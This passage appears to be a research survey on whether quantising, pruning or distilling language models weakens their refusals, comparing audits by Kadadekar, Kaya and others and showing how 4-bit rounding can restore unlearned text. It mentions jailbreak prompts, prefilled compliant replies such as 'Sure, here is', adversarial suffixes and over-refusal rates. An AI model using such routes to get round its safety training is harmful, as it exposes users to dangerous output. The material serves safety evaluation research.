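The choice of fixed input can also hide a leak. Suppose an unmasked secret byte appears on eight wires and the power depends on how many of them carry a 1. If the tester chooses 00001111 as the fixed value, four wires always carry a 1, which is also the average for random bytes. The average power is then the same in both sets, so the t-test misses the leak, even though the power reveals how many 1s the byte contains. Testing a second fixed value, such as 00000000, would expose it.

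Finding no leak on one platform also does not guarantee that another is free of leaks, as Gigerl and colleagues point out. Even on the same type of chip, a new place-and-route run can merge different tables or put different wires next to each other, so the result may not hold for the next version of the design.

Measurements can also produce false alarms. If a device does not leak, the chance that t exceeds the threshold at a given instant is about 7 in a million. A recording of four clock cycles with 800 samples each has 3,200 instants, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 2% if the samples are independent. With a million samples, a false alarm is almost certain. A tester can rule out most false alarms by recording a second set of traces and checking whether t exceeds the threshold again at the same instant.

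## Do quantised models keep refusing when their quality holds up?

Many quantised models do keep refusing, but stable quality does not show which ones. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether safety tests can be skipped or postponed when quality scores hold up, and found nine builds whose safety problems this approach could have missed. Their quality was stable or better, but their refusal rates had fallen by 12 to 68 percentage points. Audits of other builds have mostly found smaller changes, and some quantised models refuse more often than their originals.

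### A direct test of the shortcut

Kadadekar compared 51 combinations of model and number format, covering six open models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights each. Forty use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. GGUF format names give the approximate number of bits per weight, so Q8_0 is an 8-bit format and Q4_K_M a 4-bit one. The other eleven combinations are 4-bit builds made with the AWQ and GPTQ methods.

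AWQ and GPTQ run sample text through the model to find which rounding errors matter most. AWQ rescales the weights so that those multiplying the largest inputs lose the least precision. GPTQ rounds the weights in turn, adjusting the remaining ones to compensate for each error. Suppose a neuron multiplies each of two inputs by 0.44 and adds the results, but weights must be rounded to multiples of 0.1. If both inputs are 1, the correct sum is 0.88. Plain rounding turns both weights into 0.4 and gives 0.8. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.4, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.48 to 0.5, which gives 0.9.

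This works well if the two inputs usually occur together, as they did in the sample text. On a prompt that activates only the second input, the GPTQ weight gives 0.5 instead of 0.44, a larger error than plain rounding would make. If harmful requests activate the model in unusual ways, a build could do well on ordinary text and worse on those requests. Kadadekar did not test this explanation.

Each build received 735 prompts testing quality and 468 testing safety. The quality prompts included summarisation tasks, programming tasks and general questions. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a refusal), questions that invite common misconceptions, and questions designed to reveal social bias. Gemma 3 12B, a language model, judged the replies. The quality metrics included BERTScore, which measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference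 answer.

Kadadekar counts a build as a hidden failure if its quality fell by no more than 2 points and its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine builds met both conditions.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
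| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine are among the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. Two of the other four AWQ and GPTQ builds, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality as well as refusals, so a quality test would have caught them. The remaining two, both of Qwen2.5-7B, avoided both kinds of failure.

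The first two rows are odd, because rounding a model's weights is unlikely to improve its answers by 8 points. Rounding may have changed the length or style of the replies in a way that raises BERTScore. The rule counts any improvement as stable quality, and so would a developer who only sets a minimum score.

All the changes in the last column are multiples of 1/220, so each refusal rate appears to come from 220 replies. If the replies are independent, the difference between two of these rates near 50% has a standard error of almost 5 points. The losses of 12 to 16 points are therefore much less certain than the losses of more than 50 points, especially since the rule was used to select from 45 builds.

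### Formats in which little changed

Most GGUF builds refused about as often as the model they were compared with. The table shows the largest change in refusal rate, up or down, for each format, according to the Gemma judge.

| Format | Builds | Hidden failures | Largest change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
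| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Bits per weight do not explain this contrast. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3*, which covers the same formats, lists AWQ and GPTQ at about 4.0 bits per weight and Q3_K_S at 3.5, yet Q3_K_S changed refusals far less.

Differences in software may explain part of it. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds with llama.cpp but used other libraries for AWQ and GPTQ. Chimeraforge lists Q8_0, a GGUF format, as the baseline for 7-billion-weight models, so the Mistral-7B comparison apparently involves different programs. Chat models expect special markers around each message, and a program that adds them differently could change how often a model refuses, even if rounding had no effect.

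The two tables also seem to use different measures of refusal. The largest change in any GPTQ build is 51.4 points in the second table, but the first table lists a change of 68.2 points for one of them. Kadadekar counted refusals both by a judge's labels and by searching for typical phrases, and the first table probably uses the phrase count. The choice matters for smaller losses because, by the judge's labels, no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points, so the one in the first table would not reach the 10-point threshold.

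Counting refusal phrases can also show a loss of refusals when only the wording has changed. For one Mistral-7B build, the phrase count and the judge differed by 65 points, and Kadadekar found that builds with larger losses tended to open their refusals in more varied ways. The drops of more than 50 points are better supported, because the judge's scores also showed changes of that size in both AWQ and GPTQ.

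As a further check, a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and none of the hidden failures changed category. But if the categories come from the phrase count, a new judge could not have changed them. Kadadekar worked alone, used no human labels, and tested no model above the 7-billion-parameter class, so the result needs support from other audits.

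### Why a pooled correlation misleads

Quality and refusals do not rise and fall together in every model. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of a quality metric and a safety metric, and every pair was positively correlated in some models and negatively correlated in others. Calculating one correlation across all models hides this, as an invented example with two models and three builds of each shows.

| Build | Quality score | Refusal rate |
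|---|---|---|
| Model A, 8-bit | 80 | 90% |
| Model A, 4-bit | 78 | 85% |
| Model A, 2-bit | 76 | 80% |
| Model B, 8-bit | 60 | 50% |
| Model B, 4-bit | 58 | 55% |
| Model B, 2-bit | 56 | 60% |

Across all six builds, the correlation between quality and refusal rate is 0.95, mostly because model A scores better than model B on both measures. Within model B the relationship is reversed, a form of Simpson's paradox, and the build with the best quality refuses least often. The pooled figure suggests that good quality is a sign of reliable refusals, which would mislead a developer choosing between builds of model B.

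The 36 splits are weaker evidence than they look, though. Each correlation within a model uses only a handful of builds, and if the signs were random, six models would show a mix of positive and negative correlations 31 times out of 32. The splits could therefore mean that the relationship differs between models or that there is none. Either way, quality would be a poor guide to refusals, but the nine hidden failures are stronger evidence of that, as Kadadekar acknowledges.

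### AWQ in other audits

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) mostly did not see the same collapse in refusals, which is evidence against AWQ itself being the cause. They tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Six language models judged the replies, of which there were about 322,000.

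Prasad and Pal measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts to obtain harmful output that succeed. At 4 bits it stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which already had the weakest protection and rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. They consider sampling the larger risk, because at high temperatures the more vulnerable models often made different decisions on the same prompt.

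Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, also found modest changes with AWQ. On the 1,067 difficult questions they selected, the share of safe answers fell from 93.1% to 89.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 84.8% to 83.1% for Mistral-7B. Another 4-bit method, QUIK, left Llama at 93.3% but reduced Mistral to 76.4%. Their audit now covers 66 quantised variants, and no method was consistently the safest.

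*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports larger losses. At a temperature of 0.95, 4-bit AWQ quantisation raised the attack success rate from 29.8% to 42.4% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 9.4% to 17.9% for Gemma-7B. Quality fell only slightly, with the Llama model going from 6.65 to 6.51 on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10.

The 8-bit AWQ build of the Llama model already reached 39.1%, which is puzzling because 8-bit rounding changes the weights very little and Kadadekar's Q8_0 builds moved by at most 2.6 points. Some other difference between the test runs may have contributed to the rise.

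Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, retested Llama-3.2-3B, one of Kadadekar's models. After AWQ quantisation, it complied with jailbreak prompts about as often as the original model, whereas Kadadekar had measured a 22.7-point drop in refusals. The table compares the AWQ results. The measures differ between audits, but a positive number always means a change for the worse.

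| Audit | Model | Change with 4-bit AWQ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-1B | +61.8 |
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-3B | +22.7 |
| Kadadekar | Mistral-7B | +15.9 |
| Prasad and Pal | SmolLM3-3B | +17.5 |
| Prasad and Pal | Seven of nine models | 0 or below |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | +12.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemma-7B | +8.5 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | +3.6 |
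| Kharinaev and colleagues | Mistral-7B | +1.7 |
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B | +1.0 |

A general rule such as "avoid AWQ" would therefore reject many builds that refuse just as well as the original models. Earlier results were also mixed, and *Silent Alarm* cites a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues in which moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness.

### Larger models

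There is less evidence on larger models, and some of it concerns rounding the key-value cache rather than the weights. This cache holds intermediate results for all earlier tokens while a model writes a reply, and storing them with fewer bits saves memory. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested this in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, using 1,894 prompts.

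Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. The bit width at which refusals collapsed differed by up to four bits between model families, so Xu and colleagues conclude that no bit width is safe for all models. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* also reports a consistent loss of safety, with little loss of usefulness, from approximating the values a model computes as it runs. A quality test can miss these losses too, but they are not evidence of what rounding a large model's weights would do.

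The evidence on quantising weights is more reassuring about refusals. *QuantiBias* (2026), which Ferrara (2026) describes in *the model you audit is not the model you ship*, tested several open models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. It reports that the quantised models still refused harmful requests and did not start refusing harmless ones. They also kept choosing the unbiased answer in multiple-choice questions. But they volunteered stereotypes in roughly one in four answers to open-ended questions, and the study identifies increased bias as the main side effect of quantisation. A developer who tested only quality and refusals would have missed this bias.

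### Models trained with low-bit weights

All these comparisons assume that a developer tests a 16-bit model and someone then quantises it. A developer can instead train a model to work with 4-bit weights and run the safety tests on that version. The test results then apply to the weights people use. Whether the model keeps refusing becomes uncertain again only if a user converts it to another format.

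The order of low-bit training and safety testing matters. In quantisation-aware training, a model trains with rounded weights and learns to compensate for the rounding errors. Chen and colleagues applied one such method, LLM-QAT, to Llama-2-7B-Chat after its safety training, using a few ordinary, harmless conversations. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 6.65 to 6.71, but the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 16.9%. For Gemma-7B, the attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 20.7%.

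The main cause was probably the extra training, which rewarded useful answers and gave the model no examples of refusing, rather than the rounding. Rounding to 4 bits instead of 8 made little difference. The 8-bit version of the Llama model reached 15.1%, almost as much as the 4-bit one, and QLoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights on top of a quantised model, produced 41.7% at 8 bits and 42.3% at 4. A developer who finishes with quantisation-aware training therefore needs to repeat the safety tests afterwards, even if the training data are harmless.

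Kaya tested MXFP4, a 4-bit format that some hardware can process directly, by converting finished 16-bit models to it. The results do not apply to models trained for 4-bit weights, because Kaya explicitly excludes such training from the study. Comparing two versions of one model, one safety-trained at 16 bits and the other at 4, would show whether the 4-bit version learns to refuse equally well.

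### Why the audits disagree

Kaya's experiments help to separate the possible reasons because they keep the prompts and the judge fixed while changing the format. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was given 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it then continued. In another, Llama-3.2-3B was given 400 jailbreak prompts and began the reply itself. The table shows the paired shift in compliance at 4 bits, where a negative number means the 4-bit build complied less often than the original.

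| 4-bit format | Qwen2.5-3B, compliant start supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | build failed | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Plain rounding and AWQ made the Qwen model significantly more compliant, whereas plain rounding, MXFP4 and GPTQ made the Llama model significantly less compliant. The other shifts, including those from Q4_K_M in both models, are too small to distinguish from zero. The Q4_K_M result agrees with the small changes Kadadekar measured in that format.

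Two AWQ builds of the same model can still differ in the sample text, the size of the weight groups and the software used to make them. This may partly explain why the AWQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B gave such different results in the two studies, although the prompts also differed. A different experiment would be needed to tell whether the particular pattern of rounding errors is responsible, or only their size.

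The effect also depends on the model. On the same jailbreak prompts, plain rounding to 4 bits lowered compliance by 10.3 points in Llama-3.2-3B and 2.3 points in Qwen2.5-3B, and raised it by 3.8 points in Qwen3-4B, though only the change in the Llama model was statistically clear. A 2026 study of sixteen models by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, which Kaya cites, may explain this variation. They found that quantisation shrinks a model's decision margins, meaning how strongly it prefers one option to another. A model that only slightly prefers refusing may then start to comply, while one with a strong preference still refuses. That would fit the result for SmolLM3-3B, the least protected model in its audit.

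Small models may also have more trouble with the chat format. Kaya also reports that Park, Kim and Lee (2026) tested GGUF builds by placing the beginning of a compliant reply in the model's turn. The failures at 2 bits occurred mainly in the smallest models. An audit of small models at 2 bits and an audit of larger ones at 4 bits could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be correct.

The size of a measured shift can depend on the prompts. When Kaya added "Sure, here is" to the start of the reply on the same 400 jailbreak prompts, the Llama model's shift shrank from −10.3 points to −1.3. The choice of prompts also limits which changes an audit can detect. If the original model refuses every prompt in a test, the test can reveal only a drop in refusals, whereas prompts that the original refuses about half the time can reveal a change in either direction. *Jagged Robustness* (2026)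 reports that Qwen3-4B complied with 35.9% of SORRY-Bench prompts at 16 bits and 44.1% at 4 bits. This 8.2-point rise is about twice the shift that Kaya found for that model with jailbreaks and a different build.

Some safety tests barely measure refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been modified to remove its refusals. On their open-ended questions, 63.3% of its answers were safe, compared with 93.1% for the original. Both versions scored 73.9 on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, so auditors who relied on SafetyBench would have missed the loss of refusals.

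The measured size of an effect depends on who labels the replies. Kaya cut every reply off after 128 tokens, and many of the Qwen model's replies began with a warning, started to comply and then stopped at the limit. The model judge usually counted a reply as harmful only if the harmful content had already appeared, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. The Qwen model's shift under plain rounding was 6.2 points by the judge's labels and 19.4 points by the human labels (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4).

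## Is the rounding itself to blame, or would any disturbance do the same?

Rounding to 4 bits changes nearly every weight a little, as would adding random noise. If any disturbance of that size made a model refuse less, the weakness would lie in the model, and switching to another quantisation method would not help. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) comes close to this view, suggesting that generic disturbances such as quantisation, noise or hardware faults may be enough to weaken safety behaviour. If the pattern of the rounding errors matters instead, two builds with the same number of bits can behave differently, and testing one gives little information about the other. Kaya designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations, and the results mostly favour the second.

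### The rounding error

Kaya's main format uses the rounding formula documented for MLX, a machine-learning library for Apple computers. It divides each row of a weight matrix into groups of 64. If α is the largest weight in a group, β the smallest and b the number of bits, the permitted values lie

s = (α − β) / (2^b − 1)

apart, and each weight moves to the nearest one. Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.7 to 0.8. At 4 bits the step s is 1.5/15 = 0.1, so a weight of 0.437 becomes 0.4, an error of −0.037. At 8 bits the step is 1.5/255, or about 0.006, and the same weight becomes 0.435.

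Collecting these errors for a whole matrix gives

E = Q(W) − W,

where W holds the original weights and Q(W) the rounded ones. In the two models that Kaya examined most closely, E was typically about 9% as large as W. Plain rounding involves no chance, so the same model always gets the same E.

Other methods produce errors similar in size to those from plain rounding, but in a different pattern. Kaya compared the patterns using cosine similarity, which is 1 for errors with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity to plain rounding's error was about 0.3 for GPTQ and about 0.1 for MXFP4.

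### How much changes when nothing should

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, which have 3 to 4 billion weights each. Kaya recorded the main tests before collecting data for them, but in a private repository rather than a public registry. Every build of a model received the same prompts and always chose the most likely next token, so identical weights gave identical replies.

Kaya used an 8-bit build as the null, a comparison in which nothing important should change. It predicted ordinary replies almost exactly as well as the original. Even so, when Kaya started a reply and had Qwen2.5-3B continue it, only 8% of the 8-bit replies matched the original's token for token, and the judge's label changed on 9.6% of prompts. A different token early on can lead to a very different reply. But the label changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled, so the rate of harmful replies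 moved by only 0.7 points. Kaya therefore compared rates, because a changed label on a single prompt is not evidence of damage.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) describes such flips with a noise model. It studies reward models, which score two replies and prefer the one with the higher score. If the original's preference has a margin m and quantisation adds random noise of typical size σ, the preference flips with probability

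Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 16% when the margin equals σ and about 0.1% when it is three times σ. The formula worked fairly well for reward models: in every setting, at least 89% of the flips had margins below 2σ. It worked less well for some language models acting as judges. For one 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B build it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did.

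Treating rounding as random noise therefore works for some models but not others. Kaya reports a similarly mixed result from *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (2024), which compared the effects of rounding and artificial disturbances on general performance.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

At 4 bits, plain rounding produced the two clear shifts already mentioned. When Kaya supplied the start of a compliant reply, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of prompts by the judge's labels, compared with 18.0% for the original. By the human labels, the rise was 19.4 points rather than 6.2. Among the pairs of replies that the judge labelled differently, Kaya found 34 in which only the 4-bit reply was harmful and 9 in which only the original's was.

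Llama-3.2-3B showed no such shift, but when it could begin its own reply, it complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. Kaya had first noticed this drop on 200 other prompts and then tested it on the new ones. Qwen3-4B had become 10 points more compliant on the first 200 prompts, but on the new ones the rise shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

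The Llama build gave fewer harmful answers, but it did not get better at recognising harm. It also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, while its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. Qwen3-4B's refusals of the harmless jailbreak-style requests fell from 21.0% to 12.4%. Kaya had not preregistered these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the main tests.

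*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* reports some larger changes in over-refusal. At 4 bits, over-refusal rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from the same family. The average over all models rose only from 18.6% to 19.1%.

### Replacing the real error with a fake one

Kaya tested whether the two shifts depend on the real rounding error by building models with fake errors of the same size. The mirrored build uses W − E, so every error has the opposite sign and the weight of 0.437 becomes 0.474 instead of 0.4. The shuffled builds rearrange the errors within each group of weights. The Gaussian builds use random noise, scaled to disturb each row of weights as much as rounding did. Two more builds add the real error, one at half strength and one at double.

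If only the size of the disturbance mattered, the mirrored, shuffled and Gaussian builds would all shift in the same direction as the real one. The mirrored build is especially useful because a model that refuses more after any disturbance should do so whatever the sign of the errors. The table shows the change in compliance in percentage points.

| Error added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply started for it | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
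|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three builds) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three builds) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Real error, half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real error, double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random builds average +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, so neither model has a strong general tendency to move the way its real build did. Reversing the error reversed the estimated shift, and increasing the error increased it. Neither reversed-error build differs significantly from the original, but both differ clearly from the real 4-bit build. The random errors were not milder, since they made Llama-3.2-3B worse at predicting ordinary replies than the real error did.

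The result for Llama-3.2-3B is less clear. If the shift depended entirely on the pattern, the mirrored build would have moved by +10.3 points, but it moved by +3.7. The part of the shift that changes sign with the error is (−10.3 − 3.7)/2 = −7.0 points, and the part that doesn't is (−10.3 + 3.7)/2 = −3.3. Up to a third of the drop could therefore be a general reaction to disturbance. The shuffled builds also fell, by 4.8 points on average, but they may retain a little of the original pattern because shuffling keeps the total error in each group the same.

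The table also shows that random errors can move refusals. One Gaussian build made Llama-3.2-3B 6.5 points more compliant, and one shuffled build made it 7.3 points less compliant. In both models the real error had a larger effect than any of the six random ones, but if it were just another random draw, it would have a one in seven chance of producing the largest drop. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only where a shift had already appeared, which favours unusually large effects. There is therefore good evidence that the direction of a shift depends on the particular error, but much less evidence that rounding moves refusals more than random noise of the same size.

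Halving the 4-bit error in Llama-3.2-3B still lowered compliance by 5.8 points, but it raised perplexity on ordinary replies by only about 0.5%, compared with about 4% for the full error. This matters most for anyone who relies on quality metrics, because a routine check would probably miss such a small rise. No real format produces a model with the half-size error.

These experiments cover three small models from two developers. Each prompt got only one reply, although deployed models usually choose tokens with some randomness, and most replies were cut off at 128 tokens. Kaya, the only human labeller, labelled only replies whose opening had been written for the model. For two of the three models, the judge, itself a 4-bit Qwen model, agreed with those labels less than the registered plan required. The two shifts have opposite signs, so they do not support any general claim about what 4-bit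 rounding does to refusals.

If the pattern of the error matters, a quantisation method could try to choose one that preserves refusals. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, point out that standard methods minimise the difference between a layer's outputs before and after rounding, a measure that does not capture safety. Their method adjusts the model before rounding so that its predictions stay close to those of the safety-trained model and away from those of the version before safety training. With Llama-3.1-8B it scored 60.1 on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5 for the best competing method and 62.6 for the original model. But this gain is weak evidence that the method preserves refusals, because SafetyBench did not detect their loss in Kharinaev and colleagues' audit.

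### Can measurements inside the model predict the change?

Inspecting a build's internal values would be easier than reading thousands of replies, and the refusal direction is the obvious candidate. At each layer, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers, called its activations. The refusal direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful prompts and the average for harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations makes a model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

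In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found that quantisation hardly changes this direction. In two Llama models, its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.99 after 8-bit quantisation and after AWQ. They concluded that this is why quantised models stay safe. However, they compared attack success rates only for pruned models and relied on earlier studies for evidence that quantised models stay safe.

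In every quantised build Kadadekar examined, the refusal direction's similarity to the original stayed above 0.97, including some builds whose refusal rate had fallen by more than 50 points. An intact refusal direction therefore doesn't guarantee that a model still refuses.

One possible reason is that the refusal direction doesn't measure how far a given prompt moves the model along it. If the direction is (1, 0), activations of (3, 1) lie three units along it and activations of (1, 1) lie one. Kaya measured this distance, called the projection, just before the model began or continued its reply. As expected, the real error lowered the projection by 0.80 in Qwen2.5-3B and raised it slightly in Llama-3.2-3B, while the mirrored error did the opposite in both.

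This still didn't identify the builds whose compliance had changed. One of the Gaussian errors lowered Qwen2.5-3B's projection by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, but neither made the model significantly more compliant. Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit build lowered the projection by 1.42 on the jailbreak prompts, where compliance did not change significantly. That was a larger drop than in the test where compliance did change significantly. In Llama-3.2-3B, the doubled error caused the largest drop in compliance but moved the projection the wrong way.

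In each layer examined, Kadadekar also selected the 5% of neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But the difference appeared across the AWQ and GPTQ builds in general, so it could not identify the builds that had stopped refusing. Changes in the model's confidence and in its uncertainty about the first token could not identify them either.

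### When rounding erases a correction

Rounding can also undo an earlier change to a model, and the mechanism is better understood in this case. Unlearning is extra training meant to make a model forget particular material, such as private or copyrighted text. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods that also try to keep the model useful. On average, the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning, but 83% once rounded to 4 bits.

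In one case, a model's score for reproducing news articles word for word fell from 58.4 to 0.3 after unlearning. The score was 0.1 after rounding to 8 bits, but rose to 33.2 after rounding to 4 bits. Without unlearning, the model scored 34.2 at 4 bits, so 4-bit rounding had removed nearly all the effect of unlearning on this measure.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unlearning changing the weights only slightly. Suppose it lowers the earlier example weight from 0.437 to 0.431. At 4 bits, with permitted values 0.1 apart, both numbers round to 0.4 and the change disappears. At 8 bits they become 0.435 and 0.429, so the change survives.

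This cannot be the full explanation, because rounding can also enlarge a small change. If unlearning lowers another weight from 0.451 to 0.445, the rounded value drops from 0.5 to 0.4, so a change of 0.006 becomes one of 0.1. If the weights are spread evenly between the permitted values, lowering them all by 0.006 moves about 6% of them across a rounding boundary. Those weights change by 0.1 and the rest stay the same, so the average change over many weights is still about 0.006.

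*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) makes this argument and traces the failure to the training program. The program stored weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values near 0.437 are about 0.002 apart. A typical training step changes a weight by about 0.00001, so the program rounded the weight back to its old value after every step, and the changes never accumulated. Only weights near zero, where bfloat16 values lie closer together, could change. In the program that Zhang and colleagues used, 83% of the weights never moved. The weights that did move were so close to zero that some 4-bit formats gave most of them the same value before and after unlearning.

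To test this, Yuan and Yuan changed only how the program rounds a weight when storing it. With stochastic rounding, a step of 0.00001 has about a 0.5% chance of moving the weight to the next value, 0.002 away, so the average change is correct. With this method, 92% of the weights moved, and the score for reproducing text after 4-bit rounding was 0.09 instead of 30.2. Because these models had unlearned far too much, they repeated the comparison with training stopped earlier. Rounding to 4 bits then raised the score by 24.9 points when weights were stored with ordinary rounding and by 2.1 points when they were stored with stochastic rounding.

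Because the fix lets more weights change, the model may also forget text it should keep unless the developer retunes the training. The choice of 4-bit method also matters. Yuan and Yuan saw little recovery of memorised text with GPTQ and AWQ in groups of 128 weights. Zhang and colleagues, who did not state their group size, found about as much recovery with these methods as with plain rounding.

Zhang and colleagues had proposed a different remedy: making larger changes to the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. With one unlearning method, this reduced the 4-bit model's score for reproducing the Harry Potter novels from 66.0 to 0, but with another, the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also concentrates larger changes in selected layers, and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026)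 trains small additional matrices instead of changing all the weights directly.

Some unlearning methods barely have the problem. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) compared several methods on four measures of remembered text. Rounding to 4 bits raised one measure by 71 points for SimNPO but lowered all four for RMU. For the paper's own new method, no measure rose by more than 9.4 points.

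Safety training also works by changing weights, so rounding could erase it in the same way. In a small test, Yuan and Yuan trained a Qwen2.5 model to refuse, using ordinary bfloat16 storage, and found this kind of loss. Erasure might explain why Kaya's Qwen2.5-3B build became more compliant, though nobody has tested this. It cannot explain why the Llama-3.2-3B build refused more, because a model that had lost part of its safety training should refuse less.

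## What happens to safety behaviour under pruning and distillation?

Pruning deletes parts of a model and distillation trains a new one, so either can change behaviour much more than quantisation does. Pruned models often refuse fewer harmful requests, but they usually get worse at other tasks too, which makes the damage easier to notice. The damage is harder to notice in a distilled model, because it can improve at ordinary tasks while answering more harmful requests.

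### How pruning methods choose what to delete

Deleting the weights closest to zero ignores the values they multiply, and a small weight can matter a great deal if its input is large. Wanda, a widely used pruning method, takes both into account. Chhabra and Khalili give its score for the weight that connects input j to output i as

S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖,

where ‖X_j‖ is the size of input j over a sample text (the square root of the sum of its squares). Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores. Suppose a weight of 0.5 has an input of size 2, and a weight of 0.1 has an input of size 20. Their scores are 1 and 2, so Wanda deletes the larger weight first.

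The scores depend on the sample text. Suppose a third weight, of 0.8, has an input that is active mainly on harmful requests. If the input has size 0.5 on ordinary text and 30 on harmful requests, the weight's score is 0.4 on ordinary text and 24 on harmful requests. A method that uses only ordinary text would delete this weight before the other two.

Pruning methods usually score weights by running the model on ordinary text. According to *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025), existing methods by default use 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. *Ghosted Layers* (2026), which studies models with whole layers removed, also uses 128 sequences from C4 to select those layers. Web pages rarely contain a harmful request followed by a refusal, so weights that matter mainly for refusals may score low.

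Chhabra and Khalili tested whether the sample matters by deleting half the weights of two Llama models. They scored the weights once on harmful requests that Llama-2 had refused, and once on general instructions with safety-related prompts removed. The table shows how often each model then failed to refuse 100 other harmful requests, with and without an adversarial suffix, a string of characters that makes refusal less likely.

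| Model | Basis for pruning | Plain requests | With adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | not pruned | 16% | 9% |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, refused requests | 17% | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, general instructions | 17% | 24% |
| Llama-2-7B | size of weights only | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | not pruned | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, refused requests | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, general instructions | 4% | 13% |

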